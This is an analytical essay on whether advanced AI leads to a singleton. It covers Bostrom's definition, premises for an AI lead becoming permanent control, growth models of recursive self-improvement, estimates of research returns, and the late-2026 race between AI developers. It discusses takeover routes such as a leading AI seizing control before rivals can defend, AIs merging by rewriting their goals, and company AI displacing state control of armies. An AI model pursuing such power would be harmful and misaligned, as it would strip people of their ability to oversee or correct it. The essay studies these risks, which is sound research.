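# Whether advanced AI leads to a single dominant agent, and whether human enhancement can prevent it

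## What a singleton is and what is in dispute

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough that nobody inside or outside it can overthrow it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in the early 2000s. Most current argument about singletons concerns artificial intelligence. Some writers expect that a self-improving AI, or the company or state controlling it, would get so far ahead that no rival could challenge it again. Others propose enhancing humans through brain implants, drugs, genetics or emulating brains on computers, so that people keep up with AI or at least remain worth trading with.

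### The definition

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a short note published in a philosophy journal in 2006, takes the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. The agency at the top of a singleton must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It must also have effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, but the universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

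Very different things fit this description. Bostrom lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart, and an "upload", a human mind that runs on a computer and grows capable enough to dominate the world. Some singletons would have no ruler. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents obey it and can spot and punish cheats, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton if it prescribes enough to make world society act towards common goals. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures happen to arrive at the same basic values.

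On Bostrom's account, any singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which every party would gain from common restraint but none can safely show it alone. The definition doesn't require uniformity or intrusive control. A singleton could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise stay almost undetectable. A definition this broad makes it easier to believe that a singleton will emerge, but someone who believes this can then infer less about what life under it would be like.

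### What falls short, and four test cases

A firm with a monopoly controls a market, but it still pays taxes and a government can break it up, so it has neither of the two powers. A hegemonic state is stronger than any other state, but the others keep armies, form alliances and may overtake it. Jebari and Adler (2025) observe in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that the British Empire came closest to global hegemony, and even it struggled to impose military control on major powers far from Europe.

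A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals completely. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* treats it as a step toward a singleton, since whoever has the advantage could form one but might choose not to. Participants in an online reading group on the book, in the thread under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), argued over whether the United States had such an advantage in 1945, when it alone possessed atomic bombs. One thought it did. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of a great deal of territory and most of its manufacturing, and that the destruction of a few cities would not have defeated it. The United States did not try to form a singleton, and none formed.

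Several AIs of comparable power are not a singleton either. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly", in which a few systems compete in a roughly stable balance, from a "fully diluted" world, in which countless AIs deal with one another as people do in an economy. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define the usual terms, calling an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do.

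A binding world treaty that bans some class of AI systems is a harder case for the definition. If a large state can withdraw and build them anyway, there are still many agencies at the top level. If the treaty's inspectors can stop even the strongest signatory, they have something like the first power, but without control of taxes or territory they still lack most of the second. A treaty with a wider remit would come closer to creating a singleton, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent one by treaty.

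*Paths to singleton*, an essay that maps the ways AI might concentrate power, assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough to count as one agent. On that assumption, a million copies of one model with a shared goal are a single candidate for the top position. Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, but this does not guarantee that they share a goal. A million copies that bargain against each other for a million clients look more like a marketplace. And the copies are not supreme if the company that runs them can switch them all off.

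Two AIs might also divide the world by agreement. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* finds such an outcome in the *AI 2027* scenario, where the leading American system either takes over alone or agrees with its Chinese rival to split the world. The two AIs remain separate agencies if each can still break the deal and attack. They are a single agency, regardless of how many machines it runs on, if they have built an enforcer that neither can override or have rewritten their own goals into a common one.

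The last case is a company that supplies AI to every government on Earth. Those governments have police and armies that can seize its data centres. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in the reading group that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start taking everyone else's. That holds as long as the police and armies obey the governments. If they came to depend on the company's systems, and those systems obeyed the company when orders conflicted, the company would have the first power before anyone saw it use that power.

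### Bostrom's reasons, and what history can support

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question and thinks it is more likely true than not.

One reason to expect a singleton is that people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, and now into regional alliances and international bodies. If this trend continues, it ends in a single unit. Bostrom adds that new technology could help, including better surveillance, reliable lie detection, improved communications and AI. A single agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up. Public support might also grow if global problems worsen or after a catastrophe, just as the League of Nations and the United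 Nations were each founded after a world war. Bostrom concedes that some technologies, such as widespread cryptography, would hamper singletons that depend on strong central control. He also says "enlightened resistance" may make a singleton less likely if the drawbacks and risks of forming one outweigh the benefits.

The trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The newest layers, such as the United Nations, coordinate states but can't overrule the strong ones, and the number of sovereign states has grown, with UN membership rising from 51 at its founding to 193 today. Extending the trend with confidence also requires a mechanism that explains it. Jebari and Adler collect several mechanisms from the theory of international relations, where "anarchy" means only that no supreme authority can coerce states into settling disputes or obeying law. Alexander Wendt argues that people and states seek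 a secure right to recognition as equals, that only a world state can stop others from withdrawing that recognition, and that such a state is therefore inevitable. He guesses it will take about 200 years. Liberal theorists expect trade, institutions and democracy to bring states into a union in which war becomes virtually impossible.

Some of these endpoints are not singletons. Jebari and Adler's example of a liberal union is the European Union, which Britain left in 2020. Daniel Deudney, a realist in their survey, wants to divide control over nuclear weapons among separate authorities so that no single centre holds it. Of the theories described here, Wendt's comes closest to predicting a singleton as Bostrom defined it. John Mearsheimer denies that any state can dominate the globe, mainly because it is so hard to project military force across oceans. Jebari and Adler answer that nuclear-powered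 fleets, long-endurance drones, space-based assets and cyberwarfare have weakened this barrier. Oceans would hardly hinder an agent that acts through computer networks.

### The argument from AI

The case for expecting a singleton from AI in particular rests on two ideas, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, with each improvement helping to produce the next. *Paths to singleton* quotes a passage from the 1960s in which the statistician I. J. Good connected the two. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work also surpasses them at designing machines. It can therefore build a better machine, which can build a better one still. Good called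 the result an "intelligence explosion".

In practice the improvement might consist of better training methods, data, chips or software around an existing model. Good's reasoning shows that the loop can start, but not that it speeds up, since each step might be harder than the one before. Whether progress accelerates or slows down depends on a term in a simple growth equation.

To get from an intelligence explosion to a singleton takes four premises:

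1. A lead grows. The project in front uses its AI to improve its AI, and moves further ahead.
2. Rivals do not catch up by copying, theft, purchase or research of their own.
3. The leader turns its lead into control over its rivals.
4. That control lasts.

Each can fail separately. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* says that a lead grows only if self-improvement doubles the leader's capability in much less time than the second-placed project trails by. If a doubling takes six months and the rival is three months behind, the rival starts its own doubling before the leader has finished. Catching up gets easier if the leader rents out its AI or its methods leak, two possibilities that *Paths to singleton* raises. To turn a lead into control, the leader has to act before its rivals can protect themselves, a race that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model with attack and defence times. Bostrom says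 only that a singleton *might* be permanently stable, given good enough surveillance and security technology, while *Paths to singleton* assumes that it would be.

The argument needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, assuming the earlier ones hold, should think it about 41 per cent likely that all four are true.

The singleton hypothesis could be more probable than that figure, because it covers a singleton forming at any time and by any route. A world that stays multipolar this century could still become unipolar in the next, and if singletons never end, it would then stay unipolar. Suppose singletons are permanent and the chance of one forming is half a per cent a year. The chance that one exists is then 63 per cent after 200 years and over 99 per cent after 1,000. If singletons instead collapse at the same rate,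 in the long run the world has one only half of the time. Much of the confidence in an eventual singleton therefore depends on permanence, for which the argument offers the least support.

A singleton could also form without a runaway leader, if several AIs combined by agreement. *Paths to singleton* describes how a stronger AI might absorb a weaker one without a fight. If the weaker AI controls 30 per cent of their joint resources, the stronger one rewrites its own goals so that it will spend between zero and 30 per cent of those resources on what the weaker one wanted. Both avoid the losses of a war, and one agent remains. Enough of these mergers would produce a singleton even in a close race, but they depend on whether AIs can make such promises in a way that other AIs have reason to believe.

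On the forecasting site Metaculus, 51 people answering the question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* gave a community estimate of 50 per cent, with a range from 21 to 85. With so few forecasters and such a wide range, this shows little more than that informed people disagree.

### Two versions of the enhancement proposal

Human enhancement means raising people's abilities beyond the normal range with devices, drugs, genetics or emulation. As an answer to the singleton argument, enhancement has two versions, which people often confuse.

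One way human enhancement might prevent a singleton is by helping people keep pace with AI. If human minds improved about as fast as AI, no AI would get far enough ahead to dominate, and people could go on checking its work. This challenges the first two premises, but enhancement can't prevent an AI from gaining a lead if it arrives after the AI is already ahead. Enhancement could also create a singleton, since Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes an upload, which is an enhanced human.

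The other version gives up on parity and aims to keep people useful. People would be worse than AI at everything but still worth employing because of comparative advantage. A party gains by trading with whoever gives up the least of other goods to make something, even if that party could make it better itself. *Paths to singleton* explains why the strong so often trade with the weak instead of robbing them. Conquest takes a lot of resources, the most valuable thing the weak have is often their own skill, and enslaving people destroys much of that value. The same essay warns that AI could remove these reasons, because a sufficiently superior AI could conquer with few resources and copy itself to do the work of whomever it displaced. People's usefulness also would not constrain a singleton that had already formed. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that people would then keep their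 property only at the singleton's whim.

### One dominant AI or many

The dispute matters more if a single dominant AI would be worse for people than several, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think. Suppose each new AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If a single AI ends up in charge, there is a ten per cent chance that it is aligned, whereas if a large population of AIs shares power, about ten per cent of them will be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the second outcome, on the grounds that small states often get their way in coalitions and that people with some powerful AI allies might do the same.

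The expected share of power in friendly hands is a tenth whether there is one AI or many. A single AI gives a one-in-ten chance that all the power is in friendly hands, while having many AIs makes a friendly share of about a tenth nearly certain. The argument for many AIs therefore works only if that tenth gives people much more than a tenth of the safety they would get from friendly AIs in full control. It also needs the AIs' chances of being aligned to be independent. With ten independent AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 per cent, and with fifty it is above 99 per cent. But if developers all use similar training methods, one flaw could affect every system, and many AIs would then be as much of a gamble as one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hold their view tentatively and say the main danger is that people could die as bystanders in long wars between AIs. If such wars are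 likely enough, a single AI might be safer.

A multipolar world allows second attempts at alignment, whereas a singleton has to be right the first time. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its precursors, but a few years of trial and error with earlier systems produced methods that worked reasonably well. The essay adds that if attack is not much easier than defence, a population of mostly aligned AIs could also restrain a rogue one, much as societies restrain criminals.

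The same essay gives the main reason for fearing many AIs, which is that competition may wear away human values even from a good start. An AI that spends part of its income on people has less to spend on growth. If two groups begin with equal resources, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other, which looks after humans, grows by 9, the first is two and a half times as large after a century. After five centuries, the second holds about one per cent of the total. This requires no AI to turn against anyone, but it assumes that growth goes on that long, that nobody restrains the faster group, and that looking after humans never earns back its cost.

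People disagree about whether those assumptions hold. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, asked forum readers whether competition in multipolar worlds would destroy more than 90 per cent of the value that would otherwise survive. Paolo Bova, who leaned towards yes, cited models of technology races in which the players cut back on safety even when they bear much of the risk themselves. Ozzie Gooen replied that halfway reasonable parties could have smart AIs negotiate for them. Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, is more hopeful still, and judges an "ecosystem" of AIs, people and companies that depend on one another to be the most desirable of the futures compared. But Inoue's definition of that future assumes this mutual dependence, and it is uncertain whether powerful AIs would continue to depend on people.

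Bostrom sees the erosion of values as a reason to favour a good singleton, which could change the conditions of competition so that the ruthless no longer win. But when a single state ruins itself today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene or overtake it, and better-run societies elsewhere can serve as a model for reform. Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would remove these safeguards, because no society would be outside its control.

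## Whether self-improvement widens a small lead

The first premise of the argument from AI requires a lead to grow. Whether it does depends on how a gain in capability affects the speed of the next one. A short equation describes the possible cases.

### The growth equation

Let S stand for a project's capability, and suppose that

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. The right side depends only on the project's current capability, so the equation models self-improvement and leaves out everything else. The number β (beta) sets how fast further improvements get harder to make. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, S^(−β), so there are three regimes, depending on whether β is positive, zero or negative.

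With β above zero, the growth rate falls as capability rises, so progress never stops but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With β at zero, the growth rate is constant and capability grows exponentially. With β below zero, every gain raises the growth rate, and S reaches infinity at a definite date. The equation has to break down by that date, because the project runs out of chips, electricity or improvements to find.

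To see what this does to a lead, start S at 1 and put a follower on the same curve, 0.2 time units behind. When the follower sets out, the leader is ahead by a little over a fifth in all three regimes. Then they diverge:

| β | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 36 | 34.8 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 10 | 22,026 | 18,034 | 1.22 |
| −0.5 | 1.9 | 400 | 44 | 9 |
| −0.5 | 1.98 | 10,000 | 83 | 121 |

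The figures come from the equation's solution, S = (1 + βt)^(1/β), or e^t when β is zero. With β = −0.5, the leader reaches infinity at t = 2, when the follower has reached only 100.

The follower always stays exactly 0.2 time units behind, but the amount of progress made in that interval changes. Whether the lead widens also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. With β = 0.5, the ratio between leader and follower shrinks towards one, while the difference grows from 0.21 to about 1.2. The ratio is the better guide if power works like market share or relative military strength, and the difference is better if some fixed margin of skill is enough to break into a rival's computers.

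A ceiling on capability makes even an explosive lead temporary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a software explosion starting from GPT-6 could span a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, if diminishing returns don't end it sooner. Suppose the β = −0.5 curve runs until S reaches a ceiling of 100,000. When the leader reaches the ceiling, it is about a thousand times as capable as the follower, but the follower catches up 0.2 time units later. To keep its advantage, the leader has to use that time to stop the follower.

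### From Good to Christiano

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, which amounts to assuming that β isn't positive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bottleneck in one part of the loop could also prevent an explosion.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explicitly debated Good's assumption in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. They argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to put the disagreement in economic terms by asking how much extra intelligence an AI gets back when it invests its intelligence in improving itself.

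Yudkowsky described the possible outcomes of self-improvement with k, a number borrowed from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of further neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below one and sustains itself if k is above one. By analogy, a k below one gives an "intelligence fizzle". This would happen if exponentially more computing power yielded only a linear gain in performance, because an AI that used its gains to improve itself further would gain less each time and soon level off. A k just above one gives steady growth like that of the world economy, and a k far above one gives the intelligence explosion that Good described.

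Yudkowsky attributes the middle position to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, any single AI is tiny next to an economy of seven billion people, so most of the improvements in any AI come from outside it. This can be modelled by making every project's percentage growth depend on the capability of the whole world instead of its own. The ratio between the leader and the follower then stays constant, however sharply world progress accelerates. An intelligence explosion therefore widens a lead only if the leader keeps a good part of its own improvements to itself.

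Yudkowsky argues for a fast and local intelligence explosion on the grounds that an AI could improve its own intelligence in ways people never could. Farming, science and computers all brought gains, but nobody could use them to get a bigger brain or faster neurons. An AI could rewrite its software, or buy or steal more hardware, and benefit without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky also argues from evolution that large gains in intelligence need not take exponentially more effort, since going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

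The evolutionary record is weak evidence about software engineering, and Yudkowsky also gives examples that suggest different conclusions. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only linear gains in its rating, while Intel's exponentially increasing research spending produced exponentially better chips. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no "single Grand Growth Rule" and that people should model the returns on each kind of investment separately. This warning fairly applies to the equation above, which uses one constant, β, to represent everything that could speed up or slow down research. β could easily be negative for a few years and positive afterwards.

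Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a continuous takeoff in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone has an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will have one that is fairly good at it, and people will already be using that one because it is profitable. Growth would therefore speed up before the excellent AI arrives. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

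If Christiano is right, no project jumps from ordinary research to an explosion while its rivals are still doing ordinary research. But a continuous takeoff can still produce a runaway leader. The β = −0.5 curve has no jumps, yet it turns a 23 per cent lead into a ratio of 121. A continuous takeoff gives the follower and everybody else more warning, but they can't tell from continuity alone how far behind they will end up.

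### Langley's model of rival agents

Langley's *The Singleton Attractor*, an independent working paper from May 2026, turns the idea of a widening lead into a formal model of competing agents. Langley proves the main result for two agents and only conjectures it for more. If agents grow without interacting, any pair behaves like the two-agent case. But if they can copy, trade with or attack each other, a third agent can change which of the other two gets ahead, and most realistic races have at least three serious entrants.

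Langley also considers luck in research, whose effect depends on β in the growth equation. When β is above zero, a lead gained by luck tends to shrink. When β is zero, the effects of good and bad years accumulate, and the ratio between two projects tends to drift further from its starting value. If each project's annual growth varies randomly by about 20 per cent, a fourfold gap between two initially equal projects would not be unusual after 25 years. Large gaps can therefore appear without any acceleration, though the leading project may later lose its place. Early luck matters most when β is below zero. In the example above, a follower that gains 25 per cent from a single breakthrough at the start takes the lead, and then benefits from the compounding that would otherwise have left it far behind.

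Langley's result about coalitions assumes that members share on fixed terms. The growth equation shows how much such an assumption can affect the outcome. With β = −0.5, a leader at 1.23 and two followers at 1, both followers reach the explosive point slightly before the leader if each can apply just 8 per cent of the other's capability to its own research, in addition to all of its own. A little sharing can therefore overcome a 23 per cent lead. But the sharing has to continue until the end, and a member that is about to win does better by taking its partner's help and giving none. If the members expect this, the alliance might never form.

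Langley calibrated the model on training compute (the amount of computation developers use to train an AI system) and on five benchmarks, and found no significant acceleration. This is evidence against an explosion having already been under way, but only weak evidence about whether one might start later. Training compute grows mostly because companies spend more money. Benchmark scores have a maximum, so their growth slows as AI systems approach it. And people did nearly all AI research during most of the period for which such data exist, so improvements in AI did little to speed up further research.

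### How much progress fits into the lag

If growth is exponential, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time, so the lead becomes large only if the doubling time is much shorter than the lag. With a three-month lag, the factor is 2 if the doubling time is three months and about 8,000 if it is one week.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. On that trend, the leader is 26 per cent more efficient than a project three months behind, which is the same small lead as in the worked example. A three-month lead would be decisive only if the pace of progress changed greatly.

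The ratio can also rise without a negative β. If automation cut the doubling time from nine months to one and progress then continued at that rate, the ratio produced by the same three-month lag would rise to 8 during the speed-up and stay there. With a negative β, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so it eventually drops below any lag, however short.

Diminishing returns are one of three main reasons to doubt that doubling times will fall so far. Under the scaling laws that describe how language models improve with size and data, each further equal reduction in error requires multiplying the resources used. Algorithms have improved at a fairly steady percentage rate, but the field's workforce and funding grew rapidly over the same years. If inputs must grow exponentially to sustain that rate, it would fall with constant inputs. Cunningham and colleagues note that the same pattern holds in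 industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Developers also have to train each new model, which takes time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest training runs at three months or more. An AI may think of a better training method in an afternoon, but if each successor takes three months to train, a developer with a three-month lead is only one generation ahead of its rival. That could be a large advantage, but the lead is too short for a hundred rounds of self-improvement.

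Yudkowsky's example of the uranium pile shows how much the waiting time matters. In the first reactor, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It doubled this slowly because the reaction could not sustain itself without the small fraction of neutrons that came out late, from the decay of fission products. With the same k and no need to wait for late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Training runs slow AI research in the same way, because each round of improvement has to wait for them. Even if the return on each round is well above one, the process can still be slow enough for people, and rivals, to react.

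Developers can shorten the wait for a new model by training an existing one further instead of starting again. They can also rewrite the software around a model, such as its tools and memory, as fast as they can write code. An AI that learned continuously from experience would not need a successor. Chan and colleagues list post-training improvements and more efficient training as possible ways around the delay, but they say it is unclear how far either can go.

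The last reason is that new chips, data centres and power stations take months or years to build, however intelligent the designer is. Most recent research is therefore about whether an explosion could happen through software alone, while the stock of chips stays the same.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Economists usually split β into two opposing forces. Let d be the rate at which ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and let r, the "returns to research effort", be the number of times research capacity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AIs do all the research, β = d(1 − r). Progress slows when r is below one, because β is positive, but when r is above one, each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubles research capacity, so β is negative and progress accelerates.

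Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, which Ho and Whitfill drew from historical data. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A project three months behind would then trail by nearly two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

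The estimates describe what human researchers achieved, and applying them to AIs assumes that adding AIs is equivalent to adding researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects this assumption. On the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Progress in efficiency lets AI do more research with the same amount of computing on tasks it can already do, which is like adding researchers. Progress in capability increases the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

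An explosion in this model needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, the number of AI researchers keeps growing, but they have to wait for humans to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the AIs can do nearly every task, but a fixed stock of computing has to be spread across all of them. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines what happens. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A software explosion occurs in 49 per cent of simulations across these uncertainties.

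The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and for training, as Tadepalli says, so the 49 per cent is not a forecast. Adding those limits could only lower it. The most useful finding is that the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency improves, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

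The size of a lead also depends on how far r is above one. With d set at 1 for illustration, β is −0.9 when r is 1.9 and −0.07 when r is 1.07. Both count as explosions. Suppose the follower is 0.2 time units behind, as before, and the leader has become 13 times as capable as it was. If r is 1.9, the leader is by then about three times as capable as the follower. If r is 1.07, the ratio of their capabilities has risen only from 1.22 to 1.27. Near Tadepalli's central estimate, then, much of an intelligence explosion could happen with hardly any change in the leader's relative advantage.

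Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has passed the threshold today, when people still do much of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Based on the speed-ups AI engineers report, the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. So the loop isn't yet strong enough, although they find it has been getting stronger. They also warn that even a real acceleration can be temporary, because the strength of the loop changes as labour, data or computing become scarce.

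The most debated constraint is the computing power researchers need to test ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are good substitutes, so many more AI researchers could make up for a fixed stock of chips by choosing experiments more carefully. The other model assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems to be informative. In that model, labour and computing power are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

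The disagreement is about whether small experiments predict what will happen in large models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and that more research might improve this. They call the evidence mixed, which seems right. If the second model is correct, a lead in AI capability won't compound by itself, and the project with the most chips has the advantage even if its AI is a little worse.

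### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do much of the work that these models describe. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. But a company can produce much more code without making discoveries any faster if its bottleneck is deciding what to try.

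*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of that ability with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI under test designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI, the same one in every run, writes the code and runs the experiments, so the AI under test can't score well just by being good at programming. Each run gets up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding AI under the same limits, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

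The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach some score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, though the 95 per cent interval is 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled every 3 months since then.

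Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores regardless of how much chip time each model used. On that measure, scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration.

The two results are compatible because scores in this kind of work usually rise quickly at first and then flatten, so the last few improvements take most of the time. A model that does slightly better overall therefore passes the expert's final score much earlier and has a much higher multiplier. The multiplier is the better measure for a developer who wants to reach a known goal with fewer experiments, while the final score better shows how far research can get before it stalls.

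This bears on Langley's calibration, which found no acceleration in training compute or benchmark results. The final scores in *TasteVal*, the closest thing there to an ordinary benchmark result, don't show acceleration either. However, the efficiency with which AI uses experiments has accelerated. That efficiency is an input to AI progress, so it may take a while to affect the output, or may never do so if something else is the bottleneck. The later evidence gives a reason that Langley's data could not have contained to expect acceleration, but it doesn't yet show acceleration in capability as a whole.

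The speed-up increases the advantage a fixed lead gives. On the old trend, a developer three months behind had an AI about 14 per cent less efficient at experiments than the leader's. On the new trend, it is half as efficient. The new trend rests on less than a year of models, so the leader's AI could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.4 times as efficient. Measured by final scores, a three-month lead still gives an advantage of only about 15 per cent.

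Jaffe and Sherburn converted the three-month trend into a doubling for every 4.6 points on the Epoch index, then fed it into two existing models. In the AI Futures Model, using the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, the chance that better research judgement alone would set off an explosion rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better experiments gave AI a second way to speed up research, and the loop sustained itself over most of the plausible range. That result depends on AI directing all of the experiments and humans receiving none of the research budget. If a third of the budget still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only on the more optimistic half of the assumptions, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30 per cent of spending.

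Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, and their own experiments give reasons for caution. The problems come with a fast and reliable score. When they withheld the scoring method on four problems, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. They also sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Many combined or adapted known methods, but none contained a component new to the literature. This suggests that the models have improved by getting better at tuning and combining, though not that they are less original than people, since the human experts didn't invent anything either. Nobody knows how far AI research can go on tuning and combining alone.

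Saving chip-hours on one H100 also doesn't settle the dispute about bottlenecks. Doubling a model's multiplier is like doubling the time available on the same chip, which would help a developer short of computing power. But if only enormous experiments are informative about enormous models, skill at small experiments may not carry over.

*TasteVal* also gives the AI a problem to work on, whereas a research leader has to choose one. The evidence that AI can choose well is weaker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers. They estimate that human researchers agree with one another 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement with experts is an imperfect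 test, since the experts may be wrong about which research will prove valuable. But Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar pattern in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

If choosing problems remains a human job, it is the kind of task that limits overall progress in Tadepalli's model, and a leader with far better AI would still move only as fast as its best people. If models learn to choose problems as fast as they learned to design experiments, the case for a negative β becomes much stronger. Even then, the leader would have to keep the benefit to itself to widen its lead. Every model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested was already publicly available, so a developer three months behind could rent the leader's AI to run its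 own experiments, as far as the leader's terms allowed. A leader can prevent this by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would then give up the revenue that pays for its chips.

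## Whether competition concentrates AI in one developer or spreads it among many

The second premise of the argument from AI is that rivals do not catch up through copying, theft, purchase or their own research, but so far they always have. High costs, scarce chips, secrecy and government control tend to concentrate AI among a few developers, while published research, copying and the free release of models spread it to others. In late 2026, a small group of companies led the field within a few months of one another, and a larger group was a few months behind them.

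### The gaps in late 2026

Independent testers compare developers by combining many tests into one score. In November, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second with about 62 points, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60.

The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI, so differences in score can be roughly converted to time. In October, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 and Google's scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which put Google about eleven weeks of progress behind. Fable 5.2 then scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), a little over four months of progress beyond October's record.

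Gaps this small depend on the choice of tests. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Lee used Epoch's index and placed it two points above Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in October, five companies each led at least one of the nine tests. A developer can have the best overall score and still trail in the skill that matters most for a given purpose, such as breaking into computers.

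The top score on Epoch AI's list of record-setting models also passed from one company to another nine times between March 2023 and June 2026. In at least seven of those changes, the error ranges of the old and new leaders' scores overlapped. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led for about a year, and the next-longest lead by a single model lasted a little over three months.

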